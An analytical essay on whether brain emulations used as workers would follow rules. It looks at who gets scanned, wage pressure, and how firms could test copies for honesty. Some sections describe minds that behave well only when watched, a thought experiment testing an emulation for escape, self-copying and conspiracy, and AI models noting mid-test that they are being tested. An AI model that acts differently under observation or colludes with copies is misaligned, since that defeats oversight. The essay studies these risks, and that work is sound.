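# Would brain emulations follow the rules? How selection would shape an emulated workforce

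## What a brain emulation is, and what there is to judge

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as software. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines an emulation as a model that matches a brain's "internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail". The software goes through the same inner steps as the brain, down to some level such as the single nerve cell, and so behaves like the person. Nobody has yet emulated a human being. Economists are interested in the idea because an emulation that can hold a conversation could probably also do a job, and an employer could copy such a worker like any other file.

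Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs without reproducing what goes on inside it. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if a user asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. The difference also matters for honesty, because a model that has learned from records how an honest accountant writes may lack what made the accountant honest, and it could go wrong in the first situation the records don't cover.

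According to Hanson (2012), *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, making an emulation requires a detailed scan of a brain, a model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and a very large computer. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University whose writings dominate the small literature on emulated workers. Scanning at this level of detail destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces the cells from slice to slice. Modellers fit a cell model to every cell in the scan, connect the models as the cells were connected, and run the complete model.

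Making an emulation does not require anyone to understand how the brain thinks. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares it to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works. A firm could therefore run or stop an early emulation, and perhaps make a few tweaks (deliberate changes short of a redesign), but it could not rewrite the emulation's attitude to tax law.

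### How far the technology has come

Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced the largest so far in September, in *A connectomics milestone*. It covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, and they write that modelling it "remains out of reach". The largest piece of human brain imaged in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons as fully proofread. Recording a living brain's activity is harder still. No laboratory has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once.

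In March 2026 the company Eon Systems made a larger claim. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) reported 91 per cent "behavior accuracy" for a model of the fly's brain that steered a simulated body. The company's technical account two days later, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), was more modest. The model largely lacks learning, hormonal change and inner states such as hunger. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the walking, and they respond to a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. The model uses a fly's real wiring, which makes it much more than an imitation, but without learning or hunger it is some way short of a copy of a fly.

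Those gaps matter for conduct. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, argues that the hardest part of the model to get right is the set of rules by which connections between neurons change over hours and days. On its account, an emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably still speak coherently, but it would drift from the original as a person might on long-term medication, with altered learning, emotional control and personality. This is an inference from the effects of drugs and genes on living people, and there is no emulation on which to test it. If the memo is right, a firm could scan a scrupulous person and get an emulation that is articulate and competent but less scrupulous.

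Some projects that sound like emulation are simulations. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) described a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. That kind of imaging cannot pick out single neurons, so the "twin" would be a simulation no matter how well it predicted the scans.

Conventional AI has advanced much faster than the theory of emulated labour assumed. Hanson's 1994 article starts from the premise that designing a mind from scratch may be so hard that copying one comes first. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) still expected other AI to be "less than halfway to human level abilities" when emulations arrive. So far, emulation has produced only a partial fly, while AI software does skilled office work and helps with emulation research. Claude language models wrote portions of the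 code for *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), another fly simulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is "likely a few decades away", whereas the LessWrong memo predicts AI of general human ability within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Every forecast about emulated workers therefore depends on employers still wanting them, and they might not if AI can do the same work for less money.

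### Copies, saved states and clans

The hardware that runs an emulation stores its mental state as data. As Hanson describes it, a firm makes a copy by reading out this data and loading it onto another machine. The two emulations start with the same memories, skills and habits, then diverge as their surroundings differ and small random errors accumulate. Hanson expects that firms would usually ask the emulation being copied for consent and tell it what job the copy was for. All the emulations copied from one original human make up a clan.

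A firm could also store the data and use it to start identical copies at any later date, including copies of a worker as they were before some experience spoiled them. Hanson reckons that emulations could afford to save themselves at least every five minutes of subjective time, which is time as the emulation experiences it. Subjective time can differ from clock time because an emulation runs faster on more hardware. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. He takes a thousand times human speed as typical, which would fit an eight-hour working day into 29 seconds.

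Deletion is the strangest of the operations and, in Hanson's forecast, one of the most common. Short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", would do most of the work. A worker would split off a copy for a task of perhaps an hour, and the copy would then end or retire to a very slow speed. This would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever the copy learned would be lost. In the 2012 talk, Hanson described a plumber who splits into a thousand copies each morning. Each does a two-hour job, then all but one of them end, and the survivor takes the rest of the day off. The plumber remembers a life of leisure, although the copies spend nearly all their hours working.

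A more ordinary job, such as accounting, is a more useful example for judging conduct. Suppose a firm scans one accountant, trains the emulation in current tax and company law, saves its state and runs one million copies from it, one for each client. Each copy can file honest accounts or bend a rule for gain, say by booking January's sales in December to raise the year's profit. A million human accountants would differ in character, and some of them would bend the rule. The copies all start with the same character, so nearly all of them would do the same thing if given the same file. But their clients differ. If one client in a thousand presents the particular temptation this accountant gives in to, about a thousand copies will falsify accounts, and in much the same way. Judging how honest this workforce is therefore means judging how honest one person is, and in which situations that person's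 honesty fails.

### Why wages would fall towards subsistence

Whether honest or dishonest copies become common depends on who pays for copies and why, which in turn depends on wages. Hanson's 1994 argument uses the example of an emulated contract lawyer who has no particular wish for more of herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She might well agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living, which it could if its wages covered some minimum standard of living. If wages are comfortably above that minimum, the copy can borrow the money for its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until the growing supply of contract lawyers pushes the wage down to the least she will accept.

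Even if most lawyers found this repellent and refused, it would make little difference. Hanson points out that a few willing lawyers are enough, as long as there are too many of them to collude on price. The wage falls to the lowest that any capable emulation will accept, the others lose their work, and a large share of all contract lawyers end up being copies of one person. The same happens more slowly in trades where no emulation has experience. If the wage in such a trade exceeds the minimum plus the cost of learning the job, somebody can borrow the money to make copies that will learn it.

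The resulting wage is the subsistence wage: pay that only just covers the hardware, energy and other services that an emulation needs to run. Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans* quotes Hanson's fuller version, which amounts to a sum:

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + the extra payoff needed to bring a second productive emulation into the trade

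For the accountants, the middle term is almost zero. If training the first one costs $300,000, each of a million copies has to cover only 30 cents. The last term could keep pay high, because a clan with no rival could charge nearly as much as the human accountants it replaced. The argument therefore holds only if at least two clans are about equally good. Hanson estimates that by the time firms have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting services. If every tweak worked on every mind, there would be at least a million variants by then, which would make it hard for any clan to stay unrivalled.

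The estimate is theoretical, since there is no market in emulated labour to check it against. Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and accepts that minimum wage laws could raise pay and that strong global limits on copying could prevent the fall in wages. The argument also needs cheap computers. The LessWrong memo estimates that running one emulation at human speed would take about 20,000 H100 chips, which have been a standard for AI work. A million accountants would then need 20 billion chips, some 500 times the 40 million that the memo forecasts for the whole world at the end of 2026. At such a price, "subsistence" would be far above any human accountant's salary, and nobody would run emulated accountants. The step from free copying to low wages therefore seems sound to me only under the conditions economists attach to it, which are cheap hardware and open competition.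 Given those, it is difficult to see what would stop wages from falling.

Low wages matter for conduct because they leave little room for habits that reduce income. Suppose that an accountant's work brings in 1.1 times the cost of the hardware. A copy that loses a tenth of that income, whether because its scruples make it turn down work or because its dishonesty drives away clients, can no longer pay its running costs. If the work brought in four times the cost of the hardware, either copy could carry on for a long while. Whether such habits last therefore depends largely on where wages settle within Hanson's factor of four.

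### What might keep the accountant honest

A set of honest accounts reveals very little about why the accountant was honest, and writers on emulations often run several possible reasons together.

One reason people follow rules is fear of punishment. If a false filing gains $10,000 and the penalty is $100,000, an accountant who cares only about the money will file honestly when the chance of getting caught is above one in ten and cheat when it is lower. This accountant is a rule-bender even while filing honestly, because only the risk of being caught prevents the cheating.

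A norm-following accountant keeps shared rules for their own sake, or for other people's approval, even without an auditor. This is usually safer, but a group's rules can differ from the law. In an office where everyone shifts a few sales into December, the accountant who most wants colleagues' approval may be the first to join in.

Docility is a separate trait, a readiness to accept instruction and control. A docile accountant files honest accounts under an honest manager but will falsify them if a crooked one asks. An employer could easily mistake docility for good character, since the two look the same until somebody gives a bad order. Another trait is loyalty to one's own copies. Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins. An accountant might report a stranger's fraud but cover up a fellow copy's. At the extreme are what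 the researcher Carl Shulman calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

A law-abiding worker, by contrast, keeps the general law even when breaking it would be profitable or the employer orders it. Any claim that emulations would be law-abiding has to hold when no auditor is present, when an employer gives an unlawful order, and when a fellow copy is in trouble. Hanson expects the typical emulation to be older than today's workers, and so less given to lying and crime. He also warns that where enforcement is weak, competition will select for "cheating to create apparent success". The two forecasts are compatible, because a population can have a mild temperament on average and still come to consist largely of members who cheat profitably.

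### Selection and other causes of good conduct

Suppose the firm's false filings fall from 10,000 a year to 1,000. Several different changes could have caused this. The firm may have stopped running the saved state that produced most of the false filings and made more copies from another. This is selection, in which a disposition becomes more or less common because minds that have it are copied more or less often than others. The firm may instead have doubled its audits, which changes the incentives but not the minds. It may have trained one copy in accounting ethics and run the million copies from that one. Or it may have altered the mind directly, with a tweak that makes the accountant more anxious about breaking rules.

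The figures alone do not show which of these happened. If the firm later cuts back its audits, it will probably lose any gain that came from auditing, but a gain from selection can last, provided that the firm selected for honesty and not for skill at hiding fraud. Hanson distinguished some of these causes in 1994. In his account, falling wages would first favour the few people with the most extreme values. Further change would then have to wait for values to drift with age or adjust to hard circumstances, unless someone sped it up with crude methods such as drugs or torture, tried repeatedly from the same starting point.

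In practice, selection combines with the other causes because it needs differences among workers, and a million fresh copies of one accountant have hardly any. Those differences have to come from other clans, from tweaks, or from training. Hanson expects firms to want wide variation among trainees but very little among finished workers, so a firm might put a hundred copies through different apprenticeships and then copy only the best one. Whether that worker is also honest depends on how the firm defines "best".

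### The order of the questions

The questions below follow the order in which a firm would meet them, because each choice limits the next. The first is whom to scan, and whether the most productive accountants are also the ones who keep the rules. The second is whether testing can distinguish an honest copy from one that behaves well only while somebody is watching. The third is whether a tweak could strengthen or remove the accountant's attachment to rules, and how much that would harm the work. Those answers determine what kinds of accountant are on offer, so the next questions are which kind the market pays for, and how far the law can change the incentive to cheat when the offender has a million copies. Clans come next, since copies that protect one another may prosper where lone cheats fail, and then owners, who may prefer obedience to either honesty or fraud. The consequences for human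 beings, their property and their safety come last because they depend on all the other answers.

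## Choosing whom to scan: do the most productive people keep the rules?

All copies of an accountant start with the same character, so choosing whom to scan matters far more than an ordinary hiring decision. Hanson forecasts that most wages will go to the 1,000 most productive clans, and he told Paula Klein, who interviewed him for an MIT research group, that most emulations would be copies of "the best few hundred humans". Testing, tweaks and training can change a workforce later, but they have to start from the characters of those few hundred people.

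### Who the originals would be

Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, and later scans to be of young people, who are better able to learn. This change would make character harder to judge. A firm considering a 50-year-old accountant can check thirty years of audits, complaints and references, but a 20-year-old has had so few chances to steal that a clean record is weak evidence of honesty.

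Hanson considers the successful originals as able as Olympic gold medallists, billionaires and heads of state. Because such traits make people productive, he expects emulations to be smart, gritty, mindful, extraverted, conscientious, agreeable and calm, and to be married, religious and early risers more often than people are now. Honesty is not on that list. It appears with "law-abiding" in the introduction to *The Age of Em*, in a longer list of all the ways emulations would differ from people today. He mostly gives other reasons for expecting honesty: clans would be legally liable for their members and so would police them, and older minds lie less and commit fewer crimes. His case for honest emulations therefore depends more on what happens after the scan than on who is scanned.

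The argument from age is plausible but untested at the ages that matter. Hanson puts an emulation's most productive age between 50 and a few centuries of subjective time, and no human has lived to the upper end of that range. Living people may also become more honest with age for reasons that would not carry over to software, such as a body that tires or a pension to protect. The same *Introduction* describes emulations as "more defiant of rules and authority when young", which matters to any firm that keeps restarting a worker from an early saved state.

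Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, argues on Econlib (2016) that firms would instead copy the most "robot-like" humans, though his claim concerns obedience more than honesty.

### Careful workers and fast workers

Conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful, orderly and reliable, is the best reason to expect productive people to behave well. In *Do personality traits affect productivity?* (2016), Cubel, Nuevo-Chiquero and colleagues found that more conscientious people did better at a laboratory task and more neurotic people did worse. The economist Tyler Cowen reports in a Jewish World Review column (2022) that men one standard deviation above average in conscientiousness (ahead of about 84 per cent of people, on a bell curve) earn an extra $567,000 over their lifetimes, or 16.7 per cent. Conscientiousness also predicted less misconduct at work in a meta-analysis by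 Jesús Salgado and two later studies, all cited by Housman and Minor in *Toxic Workers* (2015). A firm that chose its originals for conscientiousness would therefore get some honesty even if it did not select for it.

Agreeableness, also on Hanson's list, is a less reliable route. Cowen reports that agreeable men earn significantly less. LSE's *Personality influences individual productivity and wages* found that agreeable people were no less productive than others in the experiment, and attributes their lower pay to the chores they take on for everyone else, such as booking rooms and dealing with red tape. A firm would tend to pass over agreeable people if it ranked candidates by salary, but not if it measured output under equal conditions.

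Housman and Minor's own data are less comforting, because faster workers were more likely to be fired for misconduct. The data cover 58,542 hourly workers at 11 firms, in jobs such as customer care and sales. About one in 20 lost their jobs for gross misconduct such as fraud, falsified documents, harassment or violence. The firms also measured speed and quality for some of the workers. Those one standard deviation slower than average had a 56 per cent lower risk of being fired for misconduct, and those whose work was one standard deviation better than average in quality had a 27 per cent lower risk. If accountants are similar, the fastest are more likely to falsify a file, while those who make the fewest mistakes are less likely to.

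The job test also asked applicants whether rules are made to be followed or whether it is sometimes necessary to break them. Only about 14 per cent of the records belong to people who chose the second answer. Those who said rules are made to be followed were about 25 per cent more likely, at any given point in their employment, to be fired for breaking them. Housman and Minor suspect that this answer came from applicants who said whatever they thought would get them hired. Those who said breaking rules is sometimes necessary worked just as fast as the rest, and the quality of their work was perhaps slightly better. An applicant for scanning, with millions of copies at stake, would have far more reason to give the expected answer.

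Housman and Minor estimated that replacing an average worker with one from the top 1 per cent for output saved a firm at most $5,303. Avoiding one toxic worker saved $12,489, which is what it cost to replace the colleagues who left because of that person. On these figures, a firm should put good conduct ahead of talent. Emulation would change both figures. A firm could copy a top performer a million times, so the gain from talent would grow. It could also replace an unhappy colleague by starting up a saved state, so the main measured cost of toxicity would nearly disappear. The costs that the estimate leaves out, such as lawsuits and regulatory penalties, would remain.

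The study's subjects are very different from Olympic medallists and heads of state, and it counts only misconduct that a firm discovered. To check whether cleverer workers were escaping detection, Housman and Minor added the results of two short quantitative questions to their analysis. This made no difference, but two questions cannot reveal much about how well a brilliant accountant could hide a fraud.

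### How supervisors shape a record of success

A firm choosing people to scan would judge their productivity mainly by their careers, which depend on supervisors. In *A (Bounded) Preference for Rule Breakers*, Wakeman, Yang and Moore (2025) tested whether supervisors favour people who break rules. They studied professional ice hockey, where referees penalise infractions and coaches decide who plays, using 213,850 player-game records from six National Hockey League seasons. After controlling for recent performance and fixed differences between players, they found that coaches gave players more ice time as their penalties increased, up to about nine penalty minutes over the previous five games. Beyond that, playing time fell. Teams with more penalties won less often, so the preference is hard to explain as a reward for tactics that worked.

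The effect was small, peaking at about 24 seconds on an average of nearly 17 minutes a game. It disappeared in the playoffs, where the stakes are highest, and among the fifth of players who broke the rules least.

The same researchers ran an experiment in which 224 people each watched four fictitious team-mates report dice rolls, then picked one of them for a bonus round. When one player's rolls looked honest, 4 per cent of participants picked that player. The share was 81 per cent when the rolls were suspiciously high and 51 per cent when the player reported fifteen fives in a row. The rise from 4 to 81 per cent proves little, because the cheat also scored more points, and anybody might want a high scorer. The drop to 51 per cent is more informative, since both cheats scored the same. Participants thought both were committed to the team but considered the blatant one a liability.

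If other supervisors behave like this, a very successful person has probably worked under people who tolerate small infractions and object to flagrant ones. The success may also have come from cheating. Wakeman and colleagues cite Kweku Adoboli, a trader at the Swiss bank UBS, whose supervisors praised and promoted him and tripled his pay in the year before his arrest. He cost the bank $2.3 billion. A firm looking for the bank's best traders to scan a year before his arrest could easily have chosen him.

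Entrepreneurs are relevant too, given Hanson's comparison with billionaires. In *Smart and Illicit*, Levine and Rubinstein studied how people who own incorporated businesses differ from other Americans. The survey they used has followed 12,686 people since their teens and asked about offences such as shoplifting and drug-dealing, according to PsyBlog's *Rule-Breaking Teens Make More Successful Entrepreneurs*. As teenagers, the future owners scored higher on aptitude tests, had more self-esteem and took part in more illicit activities. The combination of talent and rule-breaking helped to explain who became an entrepreneur and how much they earned. Levine and Rubinstein (2014) report in a summary for a London School of Economics blog that smart teenagers who broke rules were more likely to succeed as entrepreneurs than equally intelligent teenagers who kept them.

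Shoplifting as a teenager is different from falsifying accounts at 50. Levine and Rubinstein also note that the owners tended to be white, male and from richer families, who may be able to buy their children second chances. But the study is still closely relevant to Hanson's later scans. The evidence suggests that a firm that tried to pick the 20-year-olds with the greatest earning power would select a disproportionate number of clever people with a history of delinquency.

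### Who would volunteer

Firms would choose among volunteers, so who gets scanned also depends on who comes forward. Studies of who wants to work for the government offer a rough parallel. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times and report the numbers, with more money for higher ones. Nobody could tell whether a particular roll was false, but 34 per cent of the students reported a total above the level that only 1 per cent would exceed by luck. The students who cheated were 6.3 per cent more likely to want a government job. Hanna and Wang also gave the task to 165 government nurses, whose attendance other researchers had checked at random over two years. Nurses with above-median scores were 7.1 per cent more likely to be fraudulently absent, so the task seems to measure something about conduct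 at work.

In Denmark, *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found the reverse. People who were more honest wanted public jobs, while dishonest people cared more about money and preferred better-paid private work. Nikolaj Harmon puts the gap in cheating at 10 percentage points in CPH Post's *Finance sector attracts dishonest students, study finds* (2019). Another dice study, *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector*, found that among 441 prospective public employees in Denmark, those keenest to serve the public cheated much less.

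The results are compatible if dishonest people go wherever they expect to gain most. Hanna and Wang's model of job choice shows how. In its simplest form, a person applies to the government only if

k + g(P, C) > f(A)

Here k is the government salary and f(A) is what the private sector pays someone of ability A. g(P, C) is the further benefit of a government job, which rises with public spirit P and propensity for corruption C. A high C makes the job more attractive where officials can easily take bribes. Otherwise, dishonest people have little reason to accept a lower salary.

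Someone deciding whether to volunteer for a scan would face a similar choice, so the terms of the offer would affect who accepts. If an original receives a share of what the copies earn, and copies can earn more by cheating, the offer is worth most to people who would cheat. A flat fee and the prospect of useful work would attract people more like the Danish civil servants. The first volunteers would also need a strong motive to accept the destruction of their brains at the height of a successful career, and we can't infer from either study what that motive would be.

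In Hanna and Wang's sample, hiring only the most able applicants would not have changed the average propensity for corruption. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that selecting for ability need not also select for dishonesty.

### From a weak correlation to a thousand originals

Nobody has measured the correlation between productivity and rule-bending among the kind of people Hanson has in mind, and some studies of ordinary people find a positive correlation while others find a negative one. Suppose it is only 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. No manager would notice a correlation that weak in an office of ordinary size, and its effect becomes large here only because the selection is so severe.

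Assume that both traits follow bell curves and that firms manage to find the 1,000 most productive of the world's 8 billion people, or one person in 8 million. Those people would average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean in productivity. To find how far they differ from other people in rule-bending, multiply that figure by the correlation:

0.1 × 5.3 ≈ 0.5 standard deviations

The average original would then be readier to bend rules than about 70 per cent of humanity. The effect is larger among the worst offenders. Suppose we call the 5 per cent of people most given to rule-bending "habitual cheats", a share close to that dismissed by the firms Housman and Minor studied. A thousand people picked at random would include 50 habitual cheats, while the thousand originals would include about 130. If the correlation were −0.1 instead, as the research on conscientiousness gives some reason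 to hope, the originals would include about 14, roughly a ninth as many, even though both correlations are weak.

Pool size matters less than one might expect. If only a million people volunteered, the 1,000 most productive would still average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, and their average rule-bending would shift by about a third of a standard deviation.

Within a single trade, luck could easily outweigh the correlation. If two clans do nearly all the accounting, the honesty of the profession is the average of two people's honesty. Chance alone gives that average a standard deviation of about 0.7, which is more than the shift of 0.5. It would not be very surprising if both people were unusually scrupulous, or if both were crooks.

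There are good reasons to doubt that the relation between productivity and rule-keeping in the general population also holds among the most productive people. A thousand people are such a tiny fraction of 8 billion that all of them could keep the rules, or all break them, without noticeably changing the correlation for humanity as a whole, so no survey of ordinary workers can rule out either case. The relation may also change direction, as the hockey coaches' preference did after nine penalty minutes. People at the top of a profession have a lot to lose and many rivals watching them, and flagrant rule-breakers may have dropped out on the way up.

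Errors in measuring productivity could push the result the other way. If the records firms use to choose people have a correlation of only 0.5 with real productivity, the 1,000 people with the best records would average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in real productivity instead of 5.3. The rest of their apparent superiority would come from luck, good connections and, in some cases, undetected fraud. Firms would be selecting for those things as strongly as for talent. So rule-bending probably correlates more strongly with apparent success, which is what firms can see, than with real productivity.

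### Screening candidates for honesty

A firm could screen for honesty directly instead of relying on a correlation. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, propose something like this for the very first emulations, because they fear these could become far more intelligent than any human. They would advertise worldwide for volunteers and give them personality tests tedious enough to put off the half-hearted. The finalists would then live with one another and with the research team for as long as the budget allowed, so that the staff could see how they behave outside the application.

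Feygin and colleagues want to scan people who are compassionate, benevolent and honest. They would exclude anyone diagnosed with antisocial or narcissistic personality disorder and anyone convicted of a violent crime, though the rule on violent crime would not exclude embezzlers. They favour candidates who are passive and averse to conflict, which selects for docility at least as much as for honesty. They also want happy candidates, which could select against people who value conformity, because some of the research they cite links that value, which includes restraint from violating social norms, to lower happiness.

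The effect of screening depends heavily on the test's accuracy. The table continues the calculation above, with the correlation between productivity and rule-bending still at 0.1. In each case the firm screens the world's population for honesty, then takes the 1,000 most productive people who pass. Scores on the "weak test" correlate at 0.3 with real honesty.

| Who passes the screening | Average productivity (standard deviations) | Average rule-bending (standard deviations) | Habitual cheats per 1,000 |
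|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.3 | +0.5 | 130 |
| The more honest half, by a perfect test | 5.1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| The better-scoring half, by a weak test | 5.2 | +0.25 | 75 |
| The best-scoring tenth, by a weak test | 4.9 | −0.1 | 35 |

Even the weak test brings the originals back to about the human average for rule-following if the firm applies it strictly enough, but the people chosen are then half a standard deviation less productive. That trade-off might be worthwhile for society but not for a single firm, since a competitor that skipped the test could have slightly more productive workers.

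It is less clear that even a weak test exists for candidates who know what is at stake. Judging by Housman and Minor's applicants, asking candidates about rules could be worse than not asking. Hanna and Wang found that attitude questions predicted neither cheating at dice nor fraudulent absence among the nurses, and they warn that applicants can game questions that are too explicit. The dice task did better, probably because it does not mention honesty and players know that nobody can prove they lied. Candidates who learned its purpose would presumably report ordinary scores. Good behavior would be harder to fake over months of living with researchers, but candidates would have a strong reason to try, because the reward is, in Feygin and colleagues' words, "a form of immortality". Unlike a copy restarted from a saved state, a human candidate also remembers each test and can prepare for the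 next.

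## Testing copies for honesty before they are put to work

A firm can test an emulation far more thoroughly than a human applicant because it can restart the emulation from a saved state. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes the basic procedure. The firm saves an emulation's state, starts copies from it, and puts them through psychological tests and staged situations while observing the running software. If the firm likes the results, it makes its workers from the same saved state, since they will all begin with the motives the tests revealed. It deletes each worker before experience can change its values, after a limited time, and starts a fresh one.

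Shulman's tests measure loyalty, but a loyal accountant may not be honest. A firm that wanted law-abiding accountants would need to test copies with several kinds of temptation. It could leave a copy alone with a client's books and an easy way to move January's sales into December. To test for docility, it could have a manager order the same false entry. To test for loyalty to the clan, it could let the copy discover that a fellow copy had already made the entry. Some firms would prefer to skip the manager test, since they may want accountants who do as they are told.

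*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of whether artificial minds could keep institutions stable for very long periods, describes how testers could study a person if they had unlimited copies. They could hold thousands of separate conversations, some stressful and some relaxed, give some copies simulated drugs, and leave others in a particular environment for years. According to the study, this should give testers an excellent understanding of the person's goals.

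The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, go further in a thought experiment about an emulation called Emma. Her developers trick her into believing she has escaped into the real world, then watch whether she copies herself or attacks her enemies. They test how she responds to betrayal and bereavement, and they put copies of her together to see whether they will conspire. One stage of testing lasts about ten billion subjective years. Bradley and Saad object to such testing because Emma has at least the mental abilities of a normal adult, and it would be gravely wrong to deceive, spy on and destroy a human being in this way.

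Hanson expects emulations to agree in advance to spend some time in simulations that they cannot tell from reality. Their consent would answer part of the objection, although Bradley and Saad give little weight to consent from a mind that its developer has shaped. Simulating office work should be easy, because most emulations would work in virtual offices anyway. Adding convincing people to the simulations would cost more. Hanson thinks intelligent simulated characters would usually be too expensive, so a firm that wanted a realistic client would probably have to pay another emulation to play one.

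### Reading the accountant's mind

A firm could also look inside the emulation, and Hanson describes two ways to do this. The first is a statistical method in which software records which patterns of brain activity accompany which actions and stated feelings, then uses those patterns to infer what the emulation is feeling. Hanson expects this method to reach at least the "surface" aspects of a mind. The other method matches parts of one emulated brain to the same parts of another, then puts the second brain into the first one's state. This works best between copies that separated recently.

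Copies would make the statistical method much better than a lie detector for humans. The firm could tell ten thousand copies of the accountant to lie and ten thousand to tell the truth, to learn what lying looks like in this brain. But lying on instruction may look different from committing fraud, and an accountant who sincerely believes that the December entry is legitimate is not lying. Surface readings also wouldn't reveal a weakness for a temptation that nobody has yet offered. Testers would have to understand how the brain stores its scruples to find that weakness, and people could build working emulations without understanding this. *AGI and Lock-in* presents a more hopeful view of reading minds in depth, but mainly for AI systems that an institution has developed and selected partly for being easy to read.

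### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the accountant faces 1,000 different staged temptations and never gives in. If p is the chance of a violation in any one of them, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. At 95 per cent confidence, the firm can rule out any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The limit is where

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.003

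A violation rate of 0.3 per cent is therefore still possible after 1,000 tests. If a million accountants each meet one such temptation a day, they could commit up to 3,000 violations daily, though the true number may be zero.

More tests would lower the limit, and about three million clean results would bring it down to one violation a day. A human candidate taking one test a day would need more than 8,000 years to produce that many. If each test lasts an hour, the firm would need three million hours of testing, or three hours for each of the million accountants it will employ, and it would do this only once.

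Finding three million different temptations is difficult. Fresh copies diverge only because of their surroundings and small random errors, so running the same accountant through the same situation a thousand times gives little more information than running it once. A firm that spreads 1,000 runs over 20 situations has done roughly 20 tests. The same formula then gives an upper limit of 14 per cent, or 140,000 violations a day.

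Repeated runs let the firm change one detail at a time, such as the size of a bribe or the manager's tone, and find the point at which the accountant gives in.

Even a varied set of tests can miss a rare weakness. In the earlier example, one client in a thousand presents the temptation this accountant gives in to. If the firm builds its tests from 1,000 client files picked at random, there is a 37 per cent chance that none will include that temptation, and all million copies would then go to work with the weakness undetected.

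A dishonest client could deliberately search for weaknesses. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that experiments on exact copies could identify psychological vulnerabilities and refine attacks that work on an entire clan. A client with a pirated copy of the accountant could try ten thousand excuses for a false entry, then use the best one on every accountant the firm employs. The 0.3 per cent limit assumes that real temptations occur as randomly as the staged ones, so it does not apply once somebody chooses them.

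*AGI and Lock-in* suggests having many systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a decision independently and taking the majority vote. This would remove errors that arise by chance in one copy, but copies that share a weakness would all vote for the fraud. A reviewer from another clan would protect better against shared weaknesses.

### When the accountant suspects a test

An accountant who guesses that a temptation is staged has an obvious reason to resist it. Bradley and Saad compare this to a prisoner who behaves well to get released without sharing the prison's aims. Some AI models in 2026 write in the middle of a test that they are being tested, and there is no reason to think an emulated human would be less likely to notice.

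Testers may be able to hide the clues that a situation is a test. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that testers at least as capable as the mind they are testing would notice any flaw that could give the test away, and could design tests that leave the mind unsure whether it is being tested. The firm could have a copy of the accountant look for these flaws. This works less well for situations that are too expensive to stage. An accountant who will cheat only after ten years with the same client would pass every shorter test. At a thousand times human speed, ten years would take less than four days, but the hardware would cost as much as it would for ten years of work at normal speed, and somebody would have to play the client throughout.

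Hanson sees an advantage in the same uncertainty. He expects emulations in unusual situations to suspect a simulation, and to be especially loyal and reliable there as a result. Whether he is right depends on how strong the suspicion is and what the accountant stands to lose. An accountant who cares only about money will cheat if

(1 − q) × gain > q × penalty

where q is the accountant's estimate of the chance that the situation is staged. With the earlier figures, a gain of $10,000 and a penalty of $100,000, a suspicion of just over 9 per cent is enough to prevent cheating. To keep it at that level, the firm has to stage about one temptation for every ten real ones. For a temptation that each of a million accountants meets daily, that means 100,000 staged temptations a day. At an hour each, they would take up slightly more than 1 per cent of the workforce's time.

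A firm needs far fewer staged tests to cover rare temptations. If a real chance to steal $10 million arises once a year and the firm stages 99 fake ones, an accountant who meets one should be 99 per cent sure that it is fake. Hanson's claim is therefore most plausible for large, unusual frauds and least plausible for small everyday ones, such as rounding a figure in the client's favour, which an accountant would hardly expect anyone to stage.

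The penalty also has to matter to the copy. A copy that will end at five o'clock has little of its own to lose. It may still care about its clan, which could lose a million jobs if the firm abandons the saved state, but a copy without that attachment could cheat without fearing the penalty. The firm also has to keep staging temptations for as long as it employs accountants who are honest only because they suspect a test.

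### Choosing the version that passes

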